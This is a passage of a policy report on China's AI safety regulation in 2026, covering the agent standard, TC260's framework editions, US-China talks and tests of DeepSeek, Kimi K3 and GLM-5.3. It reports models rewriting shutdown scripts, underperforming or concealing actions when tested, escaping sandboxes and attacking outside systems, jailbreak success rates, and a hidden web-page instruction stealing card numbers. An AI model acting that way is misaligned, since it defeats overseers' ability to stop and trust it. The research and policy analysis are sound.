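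**Identity.** The railway's booking system should be able to tell when it is dealing with an agent and on whose behalf the agent is acting. Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of MIIT, warns in Xinhua's *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (2026) that agents imitate human users so closely that the usual identity checks may fail. Seven national standards released in June set out how agents identify themselves, find one another, cooperate and call on outside tools, according to Li (2026), in *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, says the aim is to make agents cheaper and more secure for businesses to use.

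**Permissions.** The agent needs access to the user's calendar and perhaps their location, but not their photographs. The standard would regulate how it gets access to such phone functions.

An agent booking a hotel calls on other companies' software. TC260's data security group has proposed a separate standard that indicates how regulators might control this. It would let an agent use only approved tools and give each one only the data it needs, so the hotel would not receive the whole conversation. Summaries in the agent's memory would get the same protection as the original data.

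A person would have to be able to step in before high-risk operations. The traveller, for example, might have to confirm the payment. For critical infrastructure and state bodies, the data security proposal would require two people to approve an action where necessary.

**Protection of inputs and outputs.** A hotel's web page might contain a hidden instruction to send the user's card number elsewhere. An agent that treats everything it reads as an instruction would send it.

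The operator would keep records of what the agent does and monitor it while it runs. If the agent books the wrong week, the records should show whether the user, the agent or the booking system made the mistake.

**Blocking and emergency shutdown.** If the agent suddenly starts to reserve forty rooms, the system should block it, and someone should be able to switch it off. Of the subjects on the list, this is the closest to loss of control, which the 2025 chatbot standard does not mention. These measures would help with an ordinary malfunction, but the outline does not indicate any test for whether an agent might try to avoid being switched off.

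Xinhua's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026) says that the risks have spread from what AI systems produce to what they do on their own, and lists leaked information, uncontrolled permissions, misused tools and departures from the user's intentions. It also says that the mandatory standard for AI agents will give regulators a legal basis for supervision, testing and market access.

### Is it too early to bind agents?

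Participants at the April meetings argued over the plan to make the standard mandatory. SESEC reports that objectors, whom it does not name, called the definition of an agent unclear and the technology immature, and feared that binding rules would come too early and hold back innovation.

The complaint about the definition seems the most serious, because firms need to know whether a standard that can bar their product from sale applies to it. A program that plans a journey and pays for it is plainly an agent, but under the outline's wording a voice assistant that sets an alarm might also count as one, since it uses a system function to carry out a request. If it does, makers of some very simple products will have to meet rules written for much riskier ones.

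The immaturity of the technology is a better argument against detailed technical limits than against having any binding rules at all. Detailed limits could be out of date by the time the standard takes effect, which would be in the middle of 2028 if it follows the labelling standard's timetable, with about six months between the final text and the start date. Logs, limited permissions and a way to stop a program are familiar from ordinary software, and they remain useful even if the models change completely.

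Despite the objections, the Standardization Administration approved the project as mandatory less than three months later. The objectors may have won a narrower scope, since Xinhua's account in July limits the standard to agents offered to the public, a condition missing from SESEC's summary in April. Xinhua could equally have been describing the same plan more fully. It adds that the standard should leave reasonable room for innovation, but gives no details.

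For now, the documents that cover agents are less binding. The authorities issued joint guidelines on agents in May 2026, and version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework has an appendix on them. On 1 July TC260 released a practice guide for people and organisations that use agents, covering the process from the initial assessment to taking an agent out of service, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*. The committee has also drafted safety requirements for how agents interact with each other and with outside tools, according to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard*.

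In November, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and a research institute under MIIT, joined a voluntary pact on agents. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight commitments, some on security and user protection and others on connecting agents and getting more industries to use them. It reports no penalty for companies that break these commitments.

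### Grading applications and testing models

A rule that treats an alarm clock and a payment agent alike will be too strict for one or too lax for the other. TC260 published a draft method for telling them apart on 15 July 2026. (China Briefing gives the end of the comment period as 13 September 2027, but this is probably a slip for 2026, which would make it 60 days.)

Under the draft, a company first classifies its application by where it is used, what it does and how capable and autonomous it is. It then estimates how likely each risk is and how bad the result would be, and places the application on one of five levels, from "low" to "extraordinarily major". The overall grade is the highest level that applies to any part of the application. If a bank used the same model to explain its opening hours and to approve loans, the first use would probably get a low grade and the second a much higher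 one.

The draft's list of risks includes physical harm, effects on people's thinking and ethical problems. The draft sets no new duties for the higher grades. According to China Briefing, regulators could later attach stricter filing, assessment or licensing requirements to them, and state-owned companies may ask for a grade in their tenders before any law requires one. Zhao has similarly called for high-risk agents to be managed separately, with clear responsibilities for those who develop, deploy and run them. If TC260 adopts the method, the authorities will be able to tighten the rules for risky products without burdening the others. But companies will grade their own applications, which gives them a reason to be optimistic about the risks.

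MIIT's safety benchmark is more traditional. On 13 July a research centre under the ministry invited companies and experts to help build it, and gave them until the following day to apply. Chen reports that it will test generative models for content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will combine automated stress tests with human oversight and cover 31 risks in five categories. The 2025 chatbot standard also has 31 risks. One aim is to find "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

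The benchmark could make testing deeper and easier to compare, since developers currently write their own question banks. However, most of it concerns the content a model produces or the information it reveals. The invitation did not come from the CAC or make the benchmark a condition of launch.

### Enforcement in 2026

Enforcement of AI rules in 2026 focused on labelling rather than on agents or companion chatbots. The authorities brought labelling cases against, among others, ByteDance's video editor, Jianying, and its image and video generator, Jimeng. Labels are easy to police because an official can make a video, look for the notice and check the file's metadata without access to the model. These cases show that regulators are willing to act against a large company, but they provide little evidence of whether regulators could detect a dangerous model.

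The companion measures had been in force for less than seven weeks by the end of August, too short a time to judge them. Provincial CAC offices review the assessment reports every year. If a provider has skipped its assessment, they can inspect the provider on site or order it to carry one out. If a service poses a considerable risk, officials can summon the company's legal representative and demand changes. Where no other law sets a penalty, the sanctions resemble those in the 2023 measures, except that officials can also order the provider to suspend new registrations and, in serious cases, can fine it.

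China has no mandatory standard for AI agents yet. Regulators can act against an agent that leaks personal data or helps spread illegal content, because general laws already cover both. However, they can't penalise a company just because its agent lacks an emergency shutdown, unless another rule requires one.

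## Loss of human control enters official policy, 2024 to 2026

The emergency shutdown in the planned agent standard reflects a worry TC260 has had since September 2024, when its AI Safety Governance Framework raised the possibility that people could lose control of AI. TC260 has issued a new edition every September since, and the latest treats the danger as much closer than the first did. Xi Jinping has also called for AI to stay under human control, and China has opened talks on AI with the United States.

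### Three editions of the framework

Framework 1.0 had a diplomatic purpose from the start. In its introduction, TC260 explains that it wrote the framework to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese proposal for international cooperation (TC260's English text, reproduced in SESEC, 2024).

In that edition, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), TC260 could not rule out that a future AI might gain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. Geopolitechs places this scenario among the framework's "derivative" risks, the indirect effects of AI on society, along with job losses and data centres' electricity use.

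Framework 2.0 added a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence to the start of the scenario. It also made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. An expert commentary on the CAC's website later explained that this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September 2026, describes behaviour that models have already shown.

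| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future AI might gain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control | The same danger, following a sudden leap in intelligence | Some models have reportedly resisted shutdown and misled testers; self-improvement may outrun human control |
| Requests to developers | General advice | Detailed measures for each stage, such as a way to return to an earlier version of a model | Safety requirements at every stage from design to retirement, with repeated testing and emergency procedures |
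| Main additions | First explicit loss-of-control scenario | A principle of preventing loss of control; first work on grading risks | Boxes on reported incidents, a warning about self-improving models, appendices on grading and on agents |

### From a future danger to reported incidents

The broadest warning is in the preface to 3.0. TC260 writes that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models optimise themselves and each improvement makes the next one easier. It calls for vigilance in case AI develops faster than people can foresee or in a direction they can't control. The passage does not specify when a developer should pause or tell the authorities.

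A box on unintended autonomous behaviour is more specific, though it relies on industry reports and names no model or company. Some models, told to shut down, rewrote or disabled the shutdown script and continued their task. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. Still others broke out of a test environment to raise their scores and then attacked real systems outside it. This last case resembles an incident in July 2026, when escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to interrupt and their safety tests harder to trust. According to a second box, on autonomous AI cyberattacks, advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks.

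TC260 still lists escape from human control among the derivative risks, but in version 3.0 it also lists deceiving testers and taking unauthorised access as flaws in the model itself, next to hallucination. This is useful for regulation because developers can test a model for flaws before release, which nobody can do for its effect on employment.

For agents, the main text covers misused identities and permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools, and memories that leak or that attackers alter. Most are closer to ordinary computer security problems than to a machine that seeks power. The appendix on managing these risks takes up nine of the Chinese version's 48 pages, three times as many as the appendix on grading. These risks also overlap a good deal with the agent standard's subjects, so the appendix may well be a preview of that standard.

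Framework 3.0 grades risks by where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it, and matches the countermeasures to the grade. This works well for products, because an agent that pays bills for ten million people would get a higher grade than the same agent in a small trial. It works less well for a model still in the laboratory. Such a model has no users or application yet, so only its intelligence would raise its grade, even though the break-outs in the first box happened during testing.

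TC260 also took economic growth into account. In the opening section, it calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority", and preventing risks the starting point and ultimate goal. A regulator could cite either phrase, depending on its aims. TC260 endorses regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies try out new technology under supervision and with some room for mistakes. It also promises timely action against risks to human survival, but on catastrophic risks in particular, it only proposes to study principles that everyone could agree on.

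### Guidance without penalties

Framework 3.0, like the earlier editions, is guidance without penalties, although press reports can make it sound like a government mandate. The introduction to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), for example, says the Chinese government issued it, but the official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names TC260 as the publisher. TC260 drafted the framework under the CAC's guidance with companies and research bodies, including the CAC's data and technology centre.

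Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state broadcaster China Central Television that 3.0 is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark, according to excerpts in China Daily. In the Chinese version of the interview, 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), he compares 3.0 to a ruler for measuring companies.

The 2024 chatbot requirements were also voluntary at first, and became an entry test because the CAC used them to judge filings. Framework 3.0 could become one in the same way, but the CAC would first have to ask applicants for evidence about shutdown or deception, neither of which is among the 31 risks that chatbots are now tested for.

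Officials did talk about testing when 3.0 came out. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the framework, describes a system that combines companies' own assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. That would make testing more thorough, since developers now assess themselves or hire someone to do it. Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology centre, said that China still lacked regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. These are sensible things to test, but most have little to do with whether a model resists shutdown.

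### An institute for talking to other countries

In February 2025, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the AI summit in Paris. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that they presented it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's top prize.

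The British and American institutes test advanced models. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that the Chinese association mainly represents the country abroad and does not test models itself. They believe that its founders are genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, but that the government probably backed it to gain a role in global discussions. The association's name fits that explanation, since the English version puts safety before development and the Chinese version reverses the order.

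The association may be losing even that diplomatic role. In September 2025 Geopolitechs expected the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese-led international body, to replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. The organisation was established in Shanghai in 2026, according to *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, 2026), an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal.

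Singer and colleagues predicted that the association would matter mainly through the influence its members gained from it, and some evidence supports this. One member is the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, whose director, Zhou Bowen, now chairs TC260's AI safety working group. He might have got that job without the association, as the head of a major state-backed laboratory. But his appointment puts someone from an institution that evaluates AI safety in charge of rules that will bind companies.

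### Xi's speech and the security minister's article

Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* noted that it was the first time he had attended. According to The Straits Times, he urged the authorities to pay close attention to AI's risks and said that AI should "always remain under human control".

TC260 quickly adopted Xi's wording. The first sentence of framework 3.0 matches, word for word, a passage of the speech quoted in *Qiushi*, and the framework's principles include keeping AI under human control at all times. TC260 had already adopted the principle of preventing loss of control ten months before the speech. Technical experts seem to have raised the problem first, and Xi's speech then gave it political weight.

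In an article of 13 September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure, and he called for stronger AI security in all areas. This threat is different from loss of control, because American models could harm Chinese networks even while their owners fully controlled them.

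Framework 3.0, published the next day, warns both of models that escape control and of AI that makes cyberattacks cheaper and easier. It also counts as a safety risk that other countries could use export controls to cut off China's supply of chips and software. All of these fit easily in one document because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which also makes it hard to tell which risk an official has in mind when calling for more *anquan*.

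### Talks with the United States

The two governments had discussed AI before, in a dialogue whose last meeting was in May 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Later that year, Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* reports that little followed. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) said that Beijing had used the Biden-era meetings mainly to gather information and had often sent diplomats without technical expertise.

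*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the first AI dialogue under Donald Trump took place in September 2026. Xi arrived for a three-day visit on 23 September. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) reports that the White House announced a continuing dialogue, with its next meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

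The channel could be useful if a developer loses control of an AI system. Suppose an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company. Without an explanation from Washington, Beijing might well take the break-in for a deliberate attack. But a government can only explain an incident it knows about, so the channel depends on companies reporting their failures promptly. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, argues for direct links between companies and researchers as well.

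Neither side agreed to slow down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had proposed a coordinated slowdown that month. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". Trump also opposed it, saying he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. According to the headline of PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), each country sees the other as the problem.

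Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen in November. Xi called for cooperation on safety, while Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). A day later, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. The Chinese government's brief account of the meeting adds little. The two sides have therefore announced a way to talk and a principle for armed forces, neither of which changes what a Chinese company must do before it releases a model.

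### The *Qiushi* essay

The essay in *Qiushi* came out on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. In it, Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid self-improvement, AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival.

According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Other readers think it reflects the journal's own view and see no change of policy. Some Chinese readers also understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress.

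The rest of the essay is mostly about international politics. Qing Yuan complains that a few rich countries own 87% of large models, and criticises unnamed countries for imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. Qing Yuan wants safety red lines but also room for industry to experiment, and does not call for a slowdown. Because trust between the major powers is low, Qing Yuan suggests that they cooperate first on less sensitive matters such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Loss of control is not on that list, which is odd if it could threaten human survival, though the subject may be too close to military and commercial secrets to come first.

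### Concern, diplomacy or national security

Policy on AI agents offers some evidence that these warnings will become rules. The joint guidelines of May 2026 name "operational loss of control" as a risk. According to The Straits Times, they call on developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from an agent's improper actions, and they leave the final decision to the user. The planned agent standard will make some such measures binding. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that the official commentary on a recent Supreme People's Court opinion treats greater autonomy as a reason to expect more care from developers and providers. For software, a court must still find that the provider was at fault.

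The standards administration approved the agent project three weeks before Xi's speech and eleven weeks before Framework 3.0, so neither can have prompted it. Framework 2.0 may have contributed to the decision, but the risk of agents leaking data or paying the wrong person would be reason enough for a standard.

The diplomatic reading explains the association and much of the *Qiushi* essay well. The release of version 3.0 nine days before Xi landed in Washington seems to support it too, but TC260 released all three editions during the yearly cybersecurity week in September. If the aim were only to impress foreigners, China would also have little reason to impose a mandatory standard on Chinese phone makers.

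National security better explains much of what China has done. Permissions, logs and emergency shutdowns protect Chinese networks against hackers as well as runaway agents, so an official who cares only about hackers would still want them. By late October China also had new export controls on AI, although Concordia AI did not expect them to end open-weight releases. The measures are just as useful for safety whatever the motive, but a security motive suggests that rules will come sooner for dangers that look like cyberattacks than for models that deceive their developers.

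The evidence that Chinese policymakers are really concerned is weakest on self-improving models. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) finds that they largely regard AI as powerful but governable. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said in May that the leadership had accepted AI safety as a subject it needed to think through, but had not made up its mind. That still seems about right. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". TC260 warned about this trend in September, but neither company has to notify the regulator before it starts training.

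## How prepared Chinese developers were by autumn 2026

The main Chinese developers are well prepared for the tests the law already requires. They have had three years to build question banks and keyword filters, and several of them helped write the 2025 chatbot standard. Developers have had more trouble with labelling, as the 2026 cases against ByteDance show, although a missing label is easy to fix.

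ChinaTalk found that the CAC's registry lists DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi only once each, however many models each family contains. A complete set of filings therefore does not mean that every model has been reviewed separately. Companies reassess updated models in-house, and outsiders don't see the results.

The chatbot tests don't cover frontier risks, so a company can have filed for years and still have no experience with them. How well it prepares for these risks depends mostly on its own choices.

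### The commitments of December 2024

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed six safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance, a trade body with close ties to the industry ministry. Some of the commitments are much easier to check than others.

| Promise | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Set up a safety team and manage risks throughout a model's life | Whether the company names a team, but not whether the team can stop a release |
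| Test models for safety, including with simulated attacks | Only what the company or its testers publish |
| Protect data | Leaks and penalties, after the fact |
| Secure the underlying software and hardware | Known breaches, after the fact |
| Be open about what models can do and where they fall short | Technical reports and other public documents |
| Support research on frontier safety | Published papers |

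The commitments are voluntary and set no level of danger at which a company must stop. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment noted in January 2025 that they closely resembled the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. But the Seoul signatories also agreed to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Z.ai signed in Seoul but had not published its thresholds by the deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025.

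The promise to test models matters most for frontier risks. If companies were keeping both this promise and their promise to be open, published safety results should be fairly common.

### 857 releases, 31 published results

They are rare. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that the nine main developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, as China Economic Review reports.

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of all releases |
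|---|---|---|
| A published safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| A published result at or before launch (included in the 31) | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The remaining 13 releases presumably came with some safety information but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model. Of the 31 results, 22 appeared only after launch. A late result is of limited use for an open-weight model because the developer can't take back the copies that people have downloaded.

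The count measures only what companies have published, and they may have tested many of the other models privately. They must have run content tests on some of them to file. But those tests do not show that anyone looked for frontier risks, and a hospital or power company abroad that wants to use a Chinese model can't read the results.

Many releases are also small variants. A developer may publish one model in several sizes, each with a general version and a version tuned for conversation. If it tests only the largest, most of the family will count as undisclosed. If only one release in ten was a distinct major model (about 86 in total) and all the published results belonged to these, the share with a result would rise to about 36%, but the share with one at or before launch would be only about 10%. Small variants could therefore explain much of the low overall figure, but probably not the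 shortage of results at launch.

The starting date also makes the record look worse, because models from 2021 and 2022 could do little harm by today's standards. A count of flagship models from 2025 and 2026 would be more informative. The same count for American developers would also help, because without it the 3.6% can't show that Chinese companies disclose less than their rivals.

### Ratings and the "Western lens"

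In the December 2025 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, expert reviewers gave Z.ai and DeepSeek a D and Alibaba Cloud a D-minus. Anthropic and OpenAI led with a C-plus, and Google DeepMind got a C. The American companies Meta and xAI also got Ds, so the grades separate the three leading companies from the rest at least as clearly as they separate American companies from Chinese ones. The grades predate the 2026 models discussed below.

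Some industry insiders dispute the standard behind such comparisons. In February 2026, as several Chinese companies prepared major releases before the Lunar New Year, insiders stressed cultural context. They said that Chinese developers had their own methods for reducing AI risks, and objected to outsiders assessing them through a "Western lens", according to The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism*. They spoke as individuals rather than for the nine companies jointly, and their comments were not a reply to the SemiAnalysis count, which the press reported eight months later.

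They have a point about disclosure. American developers began publishing safety reports when the law required little testing, whereas Chinese developers report to the CAC. The Future of Life Institute made a similar concession in its summer 2025 index, noting that public self-governance is less prominent in Chinese corporate culture and that companies rely on it less because China already regulates AI.

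The argument is much weaker for frontier risks. A model that can write working attack code is equally dangerous whoever built it, and Chinese open-weight models are used worldwide. Some Chinese researchers evidently agree that these risks are shared. Lingua Sinica, a newsletter on Chinese media and technology, describes a paper in which Shanghai AI Laboratory tested Chinese and Western models for the same hazards, which did not include politically sensitive answers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took the paper as a sign that China cares about the same risks as his company. Lingua Sinica objects that the Communist Party's idea of safety makes up a substantial part of the CAC's tests. Clark's conclusion fits the laboratory better than it fits the CAC, which developers have to satisfy.

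The shortage of advanced chips may also hold back safety testing. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* lists safety evaluation among the uses affected by the shortage, along with training and running models. A company short of chips has to choose between using them for safety tests and using them for its next model, and only the new model brings in customers.

### Two tests of DeepSeek

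Two outside organisations published test results for different DeepSeek models in the autumn of 2026. The figures are so similar that readers could easily mistake the two studies for one.

Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published the first study in October. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 as an agent, testing whether it would exceed the user's instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people. DeepSeek commissioned the second study, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), from late November. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

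| | Fangcun AI | Concordia AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | V4.1 Flash-1017 | V4 Pro 0813 |
| Funding | None from DeepSeek | DeepSeek, with the fee agreed in advance |
| First shutdown result | Disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, after a warning that shutdown was imminent | Rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases, without guardrails |
| Second shutdown result | 2%, when told explicitly to allow shutdown | 12%, with guardrails |

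In a shutdown test, the model learns partway through a task that it is about to be switched off, and the testers see whether it lets that happen. The 39% and the 40% do not confirm each other, because the models and test conditions differed. The second results differ even more, because Fangcun changed the instruction to the model, while Concordia AI added guardrails, meaning filters and other controls around the model.

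Fangcun's 2% is encouraging because an instruction is easy to give. However, someone has to remember to give it, and the model did not always obey other instructions. In one long task, it was told not to interfere with another agent's program but stopped the program to free up memory. The researchers concluded that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution". The obvious remedy is a switch that the agent has no permission to change, which the planned agent standard could require.

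Concordia AI's result matters more for open-weight models, because people who download V4 Pro get no guardrails unless they add their own. Even with guardrails, the model rewrote the script in about one of every eight cases.

Concordia AI found the model less capable in other dangerous areas than the strongest open-weight and closed models. It can help a user find and exploit weaknesses in software, but it can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beats human baselines on some biology benchmarks and may make certain laboratory problems easier to solve, for legitimate researchers and dangerous ones alike. It showed only limited ability to copy or improve itself.

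The August version was also much safer than the April one. But when the testers attacked its safeguards, adapting as they went, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18 to 47 points, depending on the type of risk. FAR.AI, an American research group, had earlier found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle, according to Stan's *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (2026).

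DeepSeek paid for the tests, which is a reason for some caution, though the terms were good. Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests, its fee did not depend on the results, and DeepSeek had no right to review or block them. The published findings include an unflattering 40%, which suggests that these terms had some effect. The larger problem is that Concordia AI will presumably want more customers, and a developer can hire someone else next time.

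A more serious weakness of both studies is that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested, which Concordia AI saw particularly often in its shutdown tests. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, in which case the true rates are higher. It might also treat the scene as fiction and do things it would not do in a real office, so the true rates could be lower. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models. Testers will therefore find the next generation of models harder to measure, even if companies allow the tests.

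### Testing before release

Both studies came out after people had started using the models. Fangcun had no private access to V4.1 Flash, so it couldn't start testing until the model's release on 17 October, and it finished on 25 October. In the week after its release, V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models, and processed about 33.6 trillion tokens (units of text) there. Concordia AI published its assessment of V4 Pro more than three months after the release of the version it tested.

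Tencent did better on timing because it had the safety firms Alice and Fangcun test its Hy4 model before release in November, as Stan reports. This is closer to what the 2024 commitments call for. The Hy4 tests and both DeepSeek studies came after SemiAnalysis stopped counting in mid-September, so the 3.6% figure may understate what companies were doing by the end of the year, although three examples from two developers do not amount to an industry practice.

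Chinese rules leave room for more outside testing. The Straits Times reports that developers may already hire outside assessors and that, under the standards, evaluation bodies and security researchers are also expected to test open models. China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, an idea Anthropic has advocated.

### Foreign tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Later reports sometimes confuse two separate findings about Moonshot's Kimi K3 from summer 2026. On 23 July, the British AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint study, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested the model with ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that gives a model a software vulnerability and measures how far it gets towards a working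 attack.

*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall for cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models. It was still the best open-weight model so far, ahead of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. More worryingly, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that its safeguards did not block requests to develop attacks, and that the model helped without objecting. Kimi K3 was therefore less dangerous than its American rivals mainly because it was less capable, and Moonshot cannot rely on that as its models improve.

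The American company Frontier Security said on 6 August that Kimi K3 had escaped from a cybersecurity test environment built by AISI, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026). Such an environment, known as a sandbox, is meant to cut the model off from outside information so that it has to solve the problem by itself.

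When a model escapes a sandbox, the sandbox had a fault and the model exploited it. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reports similar breaches involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, so the incident does not show that Moonshot is unusually careless. Moonshot still needs to plan for this kind of failure, as does anyone who downloads Kimi K3 and gives it tools.

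By September the gap in ability had narrowed. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's new model could build complete cyberattacks without human help, much as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could five months earlier. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models.

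The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had restricted access to its own model, so the company has a commercial interest in showing that open release is dangerous. But CAISI, which does not sell models, had already rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and the joint study of Kimi K3, from a different Chinese developer, had also found weak safeguards. Together, these findings make it hard to dismiss the result as commercially motivated.

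Weak restrictions have some benefits. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July break-in by OpenAI's escaped agents because more tightly restricted American models were less useful, according to The Straits Times. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. This is a reasonable argument for giving capable models to security teams, but not for giving them to everyone else with safeguards that fail so easily.

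### A framework companies could adopt

Chinese developers already had a guide to managing these risks that they could use. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide that covers the process from identifying a risk to assigning responsibility for it within the company.

The framework uses two thresholds. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a risk that the developer must not accept. Below the yellow line, the developer can release the model normally and keep monitoring it. Between the two lines, the developer must strengthen protections and control who uses the model and how. Above the red line, it should suspend development, deployment or both.

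The developer places a model by considering where people will use it, who might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make that harm possible. This is more useful than a benchmark score alone because the same ability is more dangerous in an agent with access to a company's network than in a chatbot without tools.

Shanghai AI Laboratory tested Chinese and Western models with the method in 2025. None crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the researchers couldn't rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. Those results are now out of date because models have advanced considerably since then, as GLM-5.3's cyber abilities show.

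If DeepSeek, to take an illustrative case, drew its yellow line for cyberattacks at substantial help with exploiting vulnerabilities and its red line at a complete attack on a live target without human help, Concordia AI's findings would place DeepSeek V4 Pro between the two. DeepSeek could keep offering the model as a service, with guardrails and checks on suspicious users. It could not easily justify publishing the weights, because it could no longer enforce the guardrails or the checks.

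The main obstacle to adoption is probably that taking the yellow line seriously could mean keeping a company's best model closed, when open release is how companies like DeepSeek and Moonshot compete with richer American ones. Forming a safety team or paying for an outside test costs them relatively little. A developer could avoid the problem by setting its yellow line higher, and nobody could stop it because the framework is voluntary.

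## How developers respond to stricter requirements and delays

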